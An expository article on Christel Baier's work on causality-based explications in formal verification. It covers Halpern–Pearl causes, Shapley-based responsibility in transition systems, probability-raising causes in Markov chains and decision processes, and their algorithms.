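# Christel Baier on causality-based explications and probability-raising causes in Markov models

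## Why proving a system correct does not explain it

A causality-based explication uses cause and effect to explain why a computer system behaves as it does. The idea comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science in which people build mathematical models of systems and prove things about those models. Christel Baier, a computer scientist at TU Dresden, co-wrote the textbook *Principles of Model Checking* (2008) with Joost-Pieter Katoen and has since worked on such explications with various colleagues. The German Research Foundation funded much of that work through the research centre Foundations of Perspicuous Software Systems.

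Baier, Funke and colleagues (2021) set out their programme in *From Verification to Causality-based Explications*, a survey for the ICALP conference on theoretical computer science. They argue that a proof of correctness leaves an important question open. Baier's co-authors were Florian Funke, Clemens Dubslaff, Simon Jantsch, Jakob Piribauer and Robin Ziemek, all then in Dresden, and Rupak Majumdar of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Kaiserslautern.

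### What a model checker returns

Model checking automatically tests whether a formal model of a system satisfies a stated requirement. The model is usually a finite graph, with a node for every state the system can be in and an arrow for every step it can take. The requirement is a formula in a temporal logic, a language for statements about time such as "the system never reaches an error state" or "every request is eventually granted". A program searches the graph and returns yes or no.

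When a system fails a requirement, the model checker returns a counterexample, which is a run of the system that violates the requirement. If the system meets the requirement, the model checker can provide a certificate, which is mathematical evidence that others can check without trusting the model checker. One common kind is an inductive invariant, a condition that holds at the start, stays true after every possible step and rules out the error. Baier and colleagues write that researchers turned to certificates once model checkers had become complicated enough for people to worry about bugs in them.

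Both devices raise confidence in the verdict but, according to the survey, do little else. An engineer with a certificate has a justified assertion that the requirement holds, and so knows *that* the system is correct. To understand why, the engineer needs causal links between events in the system and the outcome.

Industrial experience supports at least the first half of this. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, quotes verification engineers at IBM who found that about 20% of specifications passed "vacuously" in the first runs on a new hardware design. A specification passes vacuously when part of it plays no role in the result. For example, "a grant follows every request" is true of a circuit that can never issue a request. The proof in such a case is sound, but the IBM team always found a real problem in the design, its specification or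 its environment. When verification fails, the counterexample can be very long, so IBM's verification platform includes a tool that approximately computes which signal values caused the failure and marks them with red dots on the timing diagram.

The survey's reasons for wanting causes, apart from debugging, are social. Software controls more and more of everyday life, and small changes to it can have disastrous results. Baier and colleagues expect that wide acceptance of its role in societal decisions will eventually depend on techniques for understanding what it does. Another reason is accountability. One line of work they review searches the logs of interacting programs for the actions that caused a security violation, with the aim of supporting legal accountability.

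In a footnote they concede that philosophers dispute whether understanding is knowledge of causes, but they set the question aside as orthogonal to their work. It matters here, though, because if the doubters are right, a list of causes could be correct and still leave the engineer as puzzled as before.

### When one thing is the cause of another

Baier's lecture slides, *From verification to causality-based explications*, formalize some of the ordinary meanings of "cause". A necessary cause must happen before the effect can, and a sufficient cause always leads to the effect eventually. Both are easy to check on a graph of states, but necessary causes are too easy to find, because adding states to one leaves it necessary. For an error that cannot occur at the very start, the set of all non-error states is therefore a necessary cause. Most work in verification has instead used counterfactual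 dependence, meaning that the effect would not have happened if the cause had not happened.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl gave the standard mathematical version. Their causal models describe a situation with variables and equations. Exogenous variables stand for outside factors, and a choice of values for them is called a context. Each endogenous variable has an equation that determines its value from the other variables, with no circular dependencies. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a chosen value, and the remaining equations then determine the variables that depend on it. In a given context, the assignment X = x is an actual cause of an effect φ if three conditions hold.

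- **AC1:** X = x and φ are both true in that context.
- **AC2:** φ depends counterfactually on X = x.
- **AC3:** X = x is minimal, so that no part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2 alone.

In its simplest form, AC2 requires that some intervention on X makes φ false, which makes X = x a "but-for" cause. Halpern and Pearl needed a broader condition because many outcomes have a backup that would have produced them anyway. The version Chockler uses also allows a contingency, which sets some other variables W to new values, if two conditions hold. First, φ must be false when W has its new values and X is changed. Second, φ must be true when X is returned to its actual value, even if we make only some of the changes to W or reset any of the remaining variables to their actual values. The second condition rules out cases where the contingency alone would make φ false. There are three main versions of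 the Halpern–Pearl definition, which differ in AC2.

Engineers can use the but-for test to find which states matter to a requirement that a model satisfies. Each state carries a label, say "grant", that is either true or false there. Engineers flip the label in one state and run the check again. If the requirement now fails, they call the state covered. This test can miss states that matter. In Chockler's example, the requirement is that every request eventually gets a grant, and three grants follow one request. Flipping any one of the grants leaves two, so the requirement still holds and no state is covered, as if none of the grants mattered.

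The survey shows how a causal model repairs this. Each state s gets a variable, initially false, that is true when the label in s has been flipped. State s is a cause of the requirement's holding if there is a set Y of other states such that the requirement stays true when the label is flipped throughout Y, but becomes false when the label is also flipped in s. AC1 holds because the original model satisfies the requirement, and AC3 holds because a single state has no smaller part. For each grant, Y consists of the other two, so all three grants are causes. A model can instead count only the first grant as a cause, but it needs additional variables that record the order of the grants.

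### From causes to shares

Knowing that all three grants are causes doesn't tell us how much each one contributed. Responsibility measures how much a state, component or agent contributed to an outcome. Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed the first such measure for actual causes. If k is the size of the smallest contingency that makes the effect depend on the cause, the cause has degree of responsibility 1/(k+1). Each grant therefore has degree 1/3. In an election that ends 6–5, every voter for the winner has degree 1, because changing any one of their votes would have reversed the result. If the vote is 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote matters, so each voter has degree 1/6.

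The weakness of this measure is that it depends on the smallest contingency alone, however many others there are. Baier, Klatt and colleagues (2025), in *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety*, point out that a state which tips the balance for a single group of three scores higher than one which tips it for hundreds of groups of four. Their remedy, here as in the earlier papers, is the Shapley value, which economists devised to divide a jointly earned surplus. Let g(C) be what a coalition C of players can achieve. With n players, the value of player i is

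$$\mathrm{Sh}(i)=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Bigl(g(\pi_{\ge i})-g(\pi_{\ge i}\setminus\{i\})\Bigr)$$

where π runs over all orderings of the players and π≥i contains i and everyone placed after i. The bracket is the difference that i makes by joining the players behind it, and the formula averages that difference over all orderings. When g takes only the values 0 and 1, the Shapley value is simply the share of orderings in which i turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

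Suppose that, of three players, 1 and 3 together can prevent some outcome, as can 2 and 3, but no other pair or single player can. Each player's smallest winning coalition has two members, so a measure based on size gives each player 1/2, although player 3 is clearly in a stronger position. The Shapley value reflects this difference. When the players join one at a time, player 3 completes a winning coalition in four of the six possible orders and gets 2/3, while players 1 and 2 each do so in one order and get 1/6.

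Corto Mascle, Baier and three colleagues introduced the importance value in 2021. It treats the states of a model as players. Some states offer a choice of next step. Each coalition C of states defines a game between two sides. One side makes the choices in C and tries to satisfy the requirement, while the other makes all the remaining choices and tries to violate it. The value g(C) is 1 if the first side can force a win and 0 otherwise. A state's importance is its Shapley value in g.

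In a small railway example, a train reaches switch s1, which sends it to s2 or s3. Each of those can send it on to its destination or onto an unfinished line, where it crashes. No single switch can guarantee safety, but any two together can, so each has importance 1/3. This forward view covers every run the model allows and suits the design stage. A backward view starts from one run that has already gone wrong and suits investigating the failure afterwards.

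### Two rocks and a bottle

The game-based measure and the Halpern–Pearl tradition differ in the backward view, as a stock example from the philosophy of causation shows. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and the bottle shatters.

Suzy's throw fails the but-for test, since Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway. Under the contingency that Billy does not throw, the shattering does depend on Suzy's throw. But the contingency that Suzy does not throw would make Billy's throw a cause too, which Chockler notes most people find wrong. The usual fix is to add variables for whether each rock hits. When Billy's throw is then tested under the contingency that Suzy does not throw, the second part of AC2 allows "Billy's rock hits" to be reset to its actual value, false. With that reset, the bottle survives even though Billy threw, so his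 throw is not a cause and his degree of responsibility is 0.

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) assigns Suzy and Billy half the responsibility each for the broken bottle. It models the scene as a game tree, which records who moves when and what each player knows at that moment. A coalition is causally responsible if its members could have avoided the outcome by acting differently while everyone else's strategy stayed fixed, and if no smaller group within it could have. Neither Suzy nor Billy could have saved the bottle alone, but together they could have. If the children are added to the coalition one at a time, the second one added makes it able to prevent the outcome. Each child is second in one of the two possible orders, so their shares are equal.

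They object that the 0 depends on Billy's rock missing, which nobody decided. They attribute responsibility to agents who could have acted differently, and Billy did exactly what Suzy did with the same information. They compare the children to two assassins who, unaware of each other, shoot the same person at the same moment. Physics determines whose bullet lands first, but we would still hold both responsible.

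The example of the assassins is persuasive about blame but less so about causation. Many legal systems distinguish killing from attempted killing, and the difference can be whose bullet killed the victim. The two measures seem to address separate questions. There is good reason to leave Billy out when asking what broke the bottle, but to count both throwers when asking whose choices could have kept it whole.

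The game tree also distinguishes versions of the story that sound alike. If Billy throws only when he has seen Suzy throw, then Suzy alone could have saved the bottle, and the same calculation gives her all the responsibility. The two traditions also agree on some cases. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and one of them has the live bullet, but nobody knows which one. Chockler and Halpern give that marksman responsibility 1 and each marksman a "degree of blame" of 1/10, which is his expected responsibility given what he knows. Baier, Funke and Majumdar get the same numbers, 1 for causal responsibility and 1/10 for "strategic" responsibility, which takes into account what the players knew.

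### Looking back from a failure

Game trees grow quickly, and model checkers work on graphs with loops. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Using General Power Indices* (Baier, van den Bossche and colleagues, 2024) extends the backward view to such graphs with a construction called engraving. Given a counterexample and a coalition of states, each state on the counterexample that is outside the coalition must repeat the transition it took, while states in the coalition may take any transition. The counterexample doesn't show how the states it never visits would behave, so the pessimistic version gives them to the opponent and the optimistic version assumes they behave in the coalition's favour.

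Suppose the train went from switch s1 to switch s2 and crashed. Switch s2 could have prevented the crash on its own. Switch s1 could have sent the train to s3, but whether that would have prevented the crash depends on s3.

| Responsibility for the crash | s1 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward (no particular run) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Backward, pessimistic | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Backward, optimistic | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

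The pessimistic version assigns a share to s3, a switch the train never reached. Baier and colleagues defend this by arguing that s1 could have avoided the crash only with the help of s3. The optimistic version never assigns a share to a state that wasn't reached. For requirements of the form "never reach a bad state", it gives every responsible state the same share, so it amounts to a yes-or-no answer that a computer can find quickly. In a lost game of peg solitaire, it picks out the last position from which the player could still have won. Pessimistic responsibility ranks the states but takes far more computation. Even deciding whether a state's share is above zero is NP-complete, and nobody knows a fast general method for such problems.

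The team also modelled the tracks at Dresden Central Station and a train that reached the wrong platform. One switch got 3/4 of the responsibility because it alone could have corrected the route. Three others, which could have corrected it only together, got 1/12 each. For larger models, the tool samples coalitions at random or treats groups of states as single players. Using both methods, it handled a file-transfer protocol with 5,192 states in one second.

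The next paper, *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* (Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann 2024), is about grouping. It assigns responsibility to program modules, values of variables and actions, which a programmer can find in the code more easily than a numbered state. In one example, which again involves rocks, Rebeca fits a window and chooses ordinary glass over rock-proof glass. Ada then throws a rock and breaks it, while Julia, who could also have thrown one, does not. Rebeca's share of the responsibility is 2/3, and Ada's and Julia's are 1/6 each. Rebeca could have prevented the breakage alone, whereas Ada's restraint would have helped only if Julia had held back too. The shares measure power to prevent the breakage, so they are a sensible guide to where a repair would be most effective but absurd as a verdict on who broke the window.

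The 2025 paper extends backward responsibility from "never" requirements to "eventually" and "again and again" requirements. For "again and again" requirements, known as Büchi objectives, Baier and colleagues found a fast algorithm that decides which states have any optimistic responsibility, although the responsible states no longer all get equal shares. They also developed a method that starts with a coarse grouping of states and refines it step by step. This reduced computation by several orders of magnitude on large models with few responsible states. In a case study, they used this method to locate an error in the model of a medical laboratory.

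### Models with chance

In all these models a state offers choices, but nothing happens at random. Real components fail at random, and the rest of Baier's work on causes concerns models that include this. A Markov chain is a model that moves between states with fixed probabilities. For example, a modem with one message to send might deliver it with probability 0.8 on each attempt, lose it for good with probability 0.1, and otherwise try again. The probability x of eventual loss then satisfies x = 0.1 + 0.1x, so x = 1/9.

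A Markov decision process (MDP) adds choices. In each state someone or something picks an action, and the action fixes the probabilities of the next state. For example, the modem could have a fast mode with the figures above and a slow mode that delivers with probability 0.85, loses the message with probability 0.05 and otherwise tries again. The probability of a loss then depends on the scheduler, the rule that settles every choice. "Always fast" gives 1/9 and "always slow" gives 1/18. Both are memoryless, because they depend only on the current state. "Fast at the first attempt, slow afterwards" needs memory and gives 19/180, or about 0.106. A scheduler may also choose actions at random.

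Shapley values extend easily to such models. The survey sketches an approach in which a coalition's worth is the highest probability of success it can guarantee, rather than 1 or 0. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) takes the same approach for groups of agents and ensures, among other properties, that an agent who contributes nothing to an outcome gets no share of the responsibility for it.

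Causes are harder to carry over to probabilistic systems, where an effect may not follow its cause or may occur without it. The survey therefore relies on the principle that a cause makes its effect more probable. It compares several definitions based on this principle for Markov chains, but in 2021 it described the question as largely open for MDPs.

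## Causes in Markov chains

The probability-raising principle, that a cause makes its effect more probable, comes from philosophy. The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach gave the first fully developed probabilistic theory of causation in *The Direction of Time*, published in 1956, after his death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) illustrates the principle with smoking, which causes lung cancer in the sense that smokers are more likely than non-smokers to develop it.

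In symbols, C raises the probability of E if Pr(E | C) > Pr(E), where Pr(E | C) is the probability of E given that C happens. It may seem more natural to compare cases with the cause to cases without it, and to require Pr(E | C) > Pr(E | ¬C). The two conditions are equivalent. Let q be the probability of C, strictly between 0 and 1. The overall probability of E is then a weighted average:

$$\Pr(E)=q\,\Pr(E\mid C)+(1-q)\,\Pr(E\mid\neg C)$$

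Subtracting both sides from Pr(E | C) gives

$$\Pr(E\mid C)-\Pr(E)=(1-q)\bigl(\Pr(E\mid C)-\Pr(E\mid\neg C)\bigr)$$

Since 1 − q is positive, the two differences always have the same sign, but they can differ a lot in size. If C happens 90% of the time, the difference between the effect's probability given C and its overall probability is only a tenth of the difference between its probabilities with and without C.

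The probability-raising principle does not distinguish a cause from its effect. Multiplying Pr(E | C) > Pr(E) by Pr(C) gives Pr(C and E) > Pr(C) · Pr(E), which stays the same when C and E are swapped. If smoking raises the probability of cancer, then cancer also raises the probability that the patient smoked. The survey by Baier and colleagues therefore adds temporal priority, the requirement that a cause come before its effect. Some philosophers would rather explain the direction of causation than stipulate it, and Reichenbach hoped to derive it from statistical patterns. In a Markov chain, the stipulation is a small extra assumption because every transition already leads from an earlier state to a later one.

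### Global and strict causes

The survey's simplest definition concerns two sets of states, C and E, with no state in common. C is a reachability-cause of E if the chain has some chance of entering C before E and

$$\Pr(\lozenge E\mid \neg E\;\mathcal{U}\;C)>\Pr(\lozenge E)$$

Here ◇E means that the run eventually enters E, and ¬E U C means that it enters C without having visited E. If a run can never leave E, for example when E is a final failure, the condition simplifies to Pr(◇E | ◇C) > Pr(◇E).

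Some effects, such as "the server answers requests again and again", describe a whole infinite run rather than arrival at a state. For these, the survey takes a set of finite runs as the cause and a set of infinite runs as the effect. The effect counts as having happened once the run so far gives it probability 1. A set of finite runs is a global cause if the effect is more probable after a run from the set than it is overall, and if the effect has not already happened partway through any run in the set. When the effect is reaching some set of states, this definition agrees with that of a reachability-cause, unless some state outside that set is already certain to lead into it.

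Strict causes, which the survey calls "local", meet a stronger condition: every state in the set must raise the probability of the effect by itself. This condition is close to one that Kleinberg and Mishra (2012), in *The Temporal Logic of Causal Structures*, designed for finding causes in recorded data, such as gene activity over time. They call c a prima facie cause of e, a term from the philosopher Patrick Suppes, if the system can reach c, e then follows at least one step later with probability at least p, and the probability of e from the start is below p. Such a p exists exactly when c raises the probability of e. Baier, Piribauer and Ziemek (2022), in *Foundations of Probability-Raising Causality in Markov Decision Processes*, note that on Markov chains their strict causes match Kleinberg's, except that strict causes exclude redundant states, which a run can reach only through another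 state of the cause.

Every strict cause is also a global cause. The probability of the effect given the whole set is a weighted average of the probabilities given its members, so if each of these is above the overall probability, the average is too. The two tests coincide for a set with one member, but a larger global cause need not be strict. Baier, Funke and colleagues (2022) show this with a small chain in *On probability-raising causality in Markov decision processes*. The chain moves from its initial state to c1 or c2 with probability 1/3 each. State c1 always leads to the effect, and c2 leads to it with probability 1/4. Runs that avoid both states add 1/12, so the overall probability of the effect is 1/3 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/2.

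| Runs through | Share of all runs | Probability of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| c1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| c2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| c1 or c2 | 2/3 | 5/8 |
| neither | 1/3 | 1/4 |

The pair {c1, c2} is a global cause because reaching it raises the probability of the effect from 1/2 to 5/8. Only c1 contributes to this increase, since a visit to c2 lowers the probability to 1/4, the same as for runs that avoid both states.

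Baier and colleagues describe two situations in which it is useful to call such a pair a cause. A sensor may be unable to distinguish c1 from c2, so the pair is the only warning available. Or one agent may control both states, and an analyst may want to know whether that agent's part of the system makes the effect more likely. Baier and colleagues recommend strict causes instead for finding the states that a system should avoid to make the effect happen less often.

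Some effects have no cause of either kind among the states. The modem from the previous section has a single state in which it is still trying to send, from which the probability of eventual loss is 1/9. A failed attempt returns the modem to that state, where the probability is still 1/9, so nothing that happens before the loss raises its probability. Baier and colleagues consider this result correct whenever all non-final states lead to the effect with equal probability, since the effect is then independent of which states a run visits.

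### Causes as alarms

A strict cause can miss many occurrences of its effect. In the chain above, {c1} is a strict cause, but a third of the runs that end in the effect never pass through c1. In *Probabilistic causes in Markov chains* (2021), Baier, Funke and colleagues wanted causes that avoid this problem and could serve as alarms in a running system. Their example is an automated drone with a monitor that hands control to a person when a crash becomes likely. In the survey's version of their definition, a p-cause is a set of finite runs that meets three conditions.

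- After each run in the set, the effect has probability at least p.
- The effect has not already happened partway through any run in the set.
- Almost every infinite run that shows the effect begins with a run in the set, where "almost" allows exceptions of total probability 0.

The last condition makes the effect counterfactually dependent on the cause, because without the cause the effect has probability 0. The original paper also requires that no run in the set extend another, so that the alarm sounds only once.

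Suppose a system starts in s and can move to t or u. From t it can move to u or directly to an error, and the probability of reaching the error is at least 3/4 from both t and u. With p = 3/4, an alarm that sounds when the system first reaches t or u is a p-cause. An alarm that sounds only when the system moves directly from s to u or directly from t to the error is not a p-cause, because it does not sound on the run s, t, u, error.

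The threshold p sets the alarm's sensitivity. Baier and colleagues advise a lower p for more serious failures, but they advise against setting it below the overall probability of failure, since the alarm could then sound before the system has started. If p is close to 1, the warning may come too late. Whenever p is above the overall probability of failure, every p-cause is also a strict cause in the survey's sense, and therefore a global cause.

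Unlike causes made of states, p-causes exist for every p, as long as the effect is ω-regular. A property of infinite runs is ω-regular if a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, can recognise the runs that have it. Such properties include "never", "eventually" and "again and again" requirements. Combining the chain with the automaton, so that each state also records the automaton's current state, shows why a p-cause must exist. With probability 1, a run of this larger chain enters a group of states that it can never leave, and in each such group the effect has probability 1 or 0. Almost every run with the effect therefore has a finite beginning after which the effect is certain. The shortest of these beginnings form a 1-cause, which is also a p-cause for every smaller p.

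The guarantee does not ensure advance warning of a failure. For any p above 1/9, the only p-cause of a lost message in the modem consists of the runs that end with the message already lost, so an alarm based on it catches every loss, but only once it has happened. Baier and colleagues similarly turn any prima facie cause into a p-cause by adding the error state to it, so that any failure the original cause missed sets off the alarm when it occurs.

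### Choosing the cheapest alarm

The same failure usually has several p-causes, which Baier and colleagues compare by cost. Under the canonical p-cause, the monitor sounds the alarm at the first state from which the error has probability at least p. Under other p-causes, it waits longer. To find the p-cause with the lowest cost, they turn the chain into a Markov decision process in which the monitor chooses, at each state where an alarm is allowed, whether to sound it or continue. Each way of making these choices corresponds to one p-cause, so existing algorithms can solve the problem.

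They consider three measures of cost. The expected cost is the average cost until the alarm sounds or the system reaches safety, which suits a monitor that uses power continuously. The partial expected cost counts runs that reach safety without an alarm as zero, which suits countermeasures such as a shutdown. The maximal cost is the highest cost that any run can reach before the alarm, which matters for a drone with a limited battery. Costs can accumulate along the run or depend only on the state in which the alarm sounds, such as the drone's altitude.

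| How costs arise | Expected | Partial expected | Maximal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated, never negative | polynomial | pseudo-polynomial, PP-hard | polynomial |
| Accumulated, sometimes negative | polynomial | PP-hard | pseudo-polynomial |
| Current state only | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |

A polynomial algorithm stays practical as models grow, but a pseudo-polynomial one does so only if the costs are small numbers. PP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem in NP. When costs accumulate and are never negative, the canonical alarm minimises both the expected and the maximal cost, because waiting can never lower the cost. When only the current state's cost counts, finding the lowest maximal cost is almost as simple. The algorithm deletes the states where an alarm is allowed, in order of increasing cost, until no run can reach the error, and places the alarm on the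 deleted states.

Partial expected cost is harder to minimize because delaying the alarm can lower it. In one example, each step in the initial state adds 1 to the cost. The system then stays there with probability 1/4, enters a risky state with probability 1/4, or otherwise reaches safety. From the risky state, the error follows immediately with probability 1/2. Otherwise the cost rises by 1, and the system then reaches the error with probability 3/4 or escapes with probability 1/4. Raising the alarm in the risky state after k steps gives a cost of k. Waiting for the error gives an average cost of k/2 + 3(k + 1)/8, which is lower than k when k is above 3. The best policy therefore waits for the error in those cases, which reduces the average cost from 4/9 by 1/1152.

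In those long runs the error has probability 7/8, and the alarm with the lower cost under this measure sounds only once the error has happened. The measure includes only the cost of the alarm, so an engineer who used it for a drone would have to add the cost of a crash.

### The falling barometer

A barometer is the standard test for the probability-raising principle. In an example chain, the air pressure is low or high with probability 1/2 each. Low pressure brings a storm with probability 0.8, whether or not the barometer falls. Under high pressure, the barometer never falls and a storm comes with probability 0.1. The probability of a storm is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, but once the barometer has fallen it is 0.8. The fall comes before the storm and makes it more probable, so it is a strict cause, a global cause and a prima facie cause. But it has no influence on the weather,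 since low pressure is a common cause of the fall and the storm.

None of this matters for an alarm, because a falling barometer still warns of a storm. It does matter when strict causes are used to find states to avoid, as Baier and colleagues recommend. Gluing the needle in place would keep the system out of the "barometer falls" state permanently, but the probability of a storm would still be 0.45.

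Suppes, like Reichenbach, responded by looking for an earlier event that accounts for the effect at least as well. Once we know that the pressure is low, learning the barometer reading leaves the probability of a storm at 0.8, so low pressure "screens off" the barometer from the storm. Suppes calls a cause spurious if, once we know of such an event, the cause changes the probability of the effect by less than some small ε. In *HyperPCTL*, Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour (2018) wrote a version of this test in a temporal logic that can compare several runs of a Markov chain, so a model checker can apply it automatically. Kleinberg and Mishra object that a single screening event is enough to make a cause count as spurious, even if the cause makes a real difference alongside hundreds of other factors. It is also unclear how small ε should be.

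Ellery Eells preferred to average. He holds the other relevant factors fixed in every possible combination, or background context, K, and computes

$$\sum_i \Pr(K_i)\,\bigl[\Pr(E\mid K_i\wedge C)-\Pr(E\mid K_i\wedge\neg C)\bigr]$$

If the barometer is slightly faulty and sometimes falls under high pressure too, its score is 0, because it makes no difference in either context. (With a perfect barometer, the high-pressure term is undefined because the barometer never falls under high pressure.) Background contexts also deal with the opposite error, in which a common cause hides a real one. If most smokers live in the country and city air is worse for the lungs than tobacco, smokers may get less cancer overall than non-smokers, although smoking raises the risk in both places. However, n factors give 2ⁿ contexts, and we need to know a good deal about the causes already to choose the factors.

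Kleinberg and Mishra's test is a compromise. For each prima facie cause, it holds every other one fixed in turn and averages the differences the cause makes to the effect's probability. In the faulty barometer example, a falling reading makes no difference once the pressure is fixed, while low pressure still adds 0.7 to the probability once the reading is fixed. Kleinberg and Mishra tried the method on simulated recordings of neurons whose true connections were known. One network produced 641 prima facie causes, of which ten were genuine. The ten scored highest, but seven others also had an estimated false discovery rate of zero. Probability-raising with the right time order was therefore a very poor filter by itself, and even the improved test's shortlist needed checking.

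*Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (Rafieioskouei, Rogale and Bonakdarpour, 2025) returns to Halpern and Pearl. It uses a definition by the philosopher Luke Fenton-Glynn that compares the actual course of events only with alternatives that agree with it on a chosen set of other factors. If pressure is in that set, the barometer does not count as a cause. This depends on which factors are chosen, however, and in the paper's introductory example, a car trying to climb out of a valley, the set is empty. The method also requires chains without loops, so it could not handle even the modem example.

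The survey's definitions include no test for common causes. Baier and colleagues concede that probabilities alone often give counterintuitive results because of "latent correlations with other events". They present their definitions as forward-looking and predictive, which fits the barometer, since its fall does predict a storm. An engineer whose model includes air pressure can add a screening-off test. If the model was learned from data that left pressure out, the barometer's fall leads to a storm with probability 0.8, and no calculation on the chain can reveal that pressure causes both. The chain also contains no information about what would happen if someone held the needle still.

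## Causes in Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process can include someone holding the needle still if this is one of the model's actions. But choices between actions complicate the probability-raising principle, because the effect may be rare under one scheduler and almost certain under another. A definition of cause must therefore specify which schedulers it applies to.

Baier and colleagues proposed a definition of causes in Markov decision processes at the 2022 FoSSaCS conference on the foundations of software science. Under this definition, a set of states is a cause only if it raises the probability of the effect under every scheduler that has some chance of reaching the set. A longer journal version followed in January 2024.

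### Raising the probability under every scheduler

The effect is a set E of final states, and the candidate cause C is a set of other states. To keep out redundant states, the definition requires that a run can reach each state of C without first passing through another. Let Pr with a superscript σ be the probability under scheduler σ. C is a global cause (GPR cause in the papers) if

$$\Pr\nolimits^{\sigma}(\lozenge E\mid\lozenge C)>\Pr\nolimits^{\sigma}(\lozenge E)\quad\text{for every }\sigma\text{ with }\Pr\nolimits^{\sigma}(\lozenge C)>0$$

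It is a strict cause (SPR cause) if, for every state c in C,

$$\Pr\nolimits^{\sigma}(\lozenge E\mid\neg C\;\mathcal{U}\;c)>\Pr\nolimits^{\sigma}(\lozenge E)\quad\text{for every }\sigma\text{ with }\Pr\nolimits^{\sigma}(\neg C\;\mathcal{U}\;c)>0$$

Here ¬C U c means that c is the first state of C that the run visits. Both sides of each inequality use the same scheduler, so the definition never compares different schedulers. The averaging argument used for Markov chains also shows that every strict cause is a global cause.

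Baier and colleagues quantify over all schedulers because they want probability-raising to be inherent in the model, regardless of how its nondeterministic choices are resolved. This suits verification, where those choices often represent unpredictable users or environments.

Baier and colleagues recommend using strict and global causes in the same situations as for Markov chains. To find out which agent's decisions might cause the effect, an analyst divides the non-final states among the agents and checks whether each agent's states form a global cause. Some of an agent's states may be reachable only through others, which would break the rule against redundant states, but Baier and colleagues note that dropping this rule does not affect their algorithms. A positive result, however, means that the effect is more likely once a run reaches the agent's states, even if the agent then makes the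 best choice every time.

### Memory and coin tosses

Two small examples show that checking only simple schedulers isn't enough. In the first, a run goes from the start to a state s with probability 1/2 and otherwise ends without the effect. In s, action α leads to the effect with probability 1/4 and otherwise ends the run without it. Action β leads to the effect with probability 1/2 and otherwise to state c, which always returns to s.

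A memoryless scheduler treats every visit to s alike. If the effect has probability x from s, it also has probability x after c, but only x/2 overall. So c raises the probability of the effect under every memoryless scheduler that can reach c. A scheduler with memory can choose β on the first visit to s and α on the second. The overall probability of the effect is then 1/2 × (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4) = 5/16, but after c it is only 1/4, so c is not a cause.

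In the second example, action α at the start leads straight to the effect. Action β leads to c with probability 1/2 and otherwise to a harmless end, and c leads to the effect with probability 1/2. "Always α" never reaches c, so the condition doesn't apply to it. "Always β" gives the effect a probability of 1/4 overall and 1/2 after c. These are the only schedulers without randomness, so c satisfies the condition if we consider only those. But if a scheduler chooses α and β with probability 1/2 each, the overall probability is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 5/8, which is higher than the 1/2 after c. Reaching c doesn't raise the probability of the effect under any scheduler that chooses α with probability 1/3 or more, so c is not a cause.

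The second verdict is debatable. If a scheduler chooses between α and β at random, reaching c lowers the probability of the effect because it shows that the scheduler did not choose α. But reaching c raises that probability under a scheduler that always chooses β. The definition still rules out c as a cause, since a single scheduler is enough to disqualify it.

### Testing a single state

There are infinitely many schedulers, but testing a single state c takes only two calculations. Under a given scheduler, let q be the probability of reaching c, v the probability of the effect after c, and r the probability that the effect happens without a visit to c. Then c raises the probability of the effect if

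$$v>qv+r,\quad\text{or equivalently}\quad(1-q)\,v>r$$

The scheduler's choices after c change v but not q or r, and a lower v makes the inequality harder to satisfy. It is therefore enough to check the schedulers that minimize the probability of the effect after reaching c. The algorithm has three steps.

1. Compute w, the lowest probability of the effect from c under any scheduler.
2. Replace the actions in c with a single action that leads to the effect with probability w and otherwise to a harmless end.
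3. Compute m, the highest probability of the effect from the start in this altered model.

If w is greater than m, then c is a cause. When w is less than m, c is not a cause, even though the scheduler that achieves m may never visit c. Another scheduler can make the same choices with a probability close to 1 and otherwise head for c, which keeps the overall probability above w. Both examples are of this kind, with w = 1/4 and m = 5/16 in the one with memory, and w = 1/2 and m = 1 in the one with the coin.

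If w and m are equal, the algorithm deletes every action that does not achieve the maximum and checks whether a run can still reach c. If it can, some scheduler reaches c with an overall effect probability of exactly w, so c does not raise that probability. If it cannot, every scheduler that visits c has an overall effect probability below w, so c is a cause. Baier and colleagues give an example in which w and m are both 1/4 and c is a cause because the only action at the start that achieves the maximum never leads to c.

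Standard algorithms compute w and m in polynomial time. The argument also shows that, to disqualify c, a scheduler only has to remember whether the run has visited c yet. For a strict cause with several states, Baier and colleagues run the test on each state separately, which is enough if no state in the set can lead to another.

The test assumes that the transition probabilities are known exactly. Oura and Ito (2025), in *Probability-Raising Causality for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes with PAC Guarantees*, call this "often unrealistic" for complicated systems. They draw random samples of the uncertain probabilities and run the single-state test unchanged on each resulting model. They then calculate a lower bound on the probability that a set is a strict cause. For example, if they draw 1,000 samples and the set passes the test in every one, they can be 99% confident that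 this probability is at least 0.995.

In their case study, a robot crosses a 10 × 10 grid with three obstacles and some forbidden cells. Two of the neighbouring cells are especially risky. The robot enters a forbidden cell with a probability between 0.45 and 0.6 from one, and between 0.5 and 0.7 from the other. The causes depend on which of the two cells is riskier. In one version of the grid, a calculation with average probabilities found only the causes for the more common case, while the sampling method found the causes for both cases.

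### Sets of states

A model with many states has too many sets of states to test one by one. Baier and colleagues state that an effect has a cause of either kind exactly when some single state is a cause, so testing single states is enough to decide whether a cause exists. In a Markov chain, this follows from the averaging argument. If the average probability of the effect over a set is above the overall probability, so is the highest probability in the set, and the state with that probability is a cause by itself. For MDPs, they apply the same argument to the lowest probabilities.

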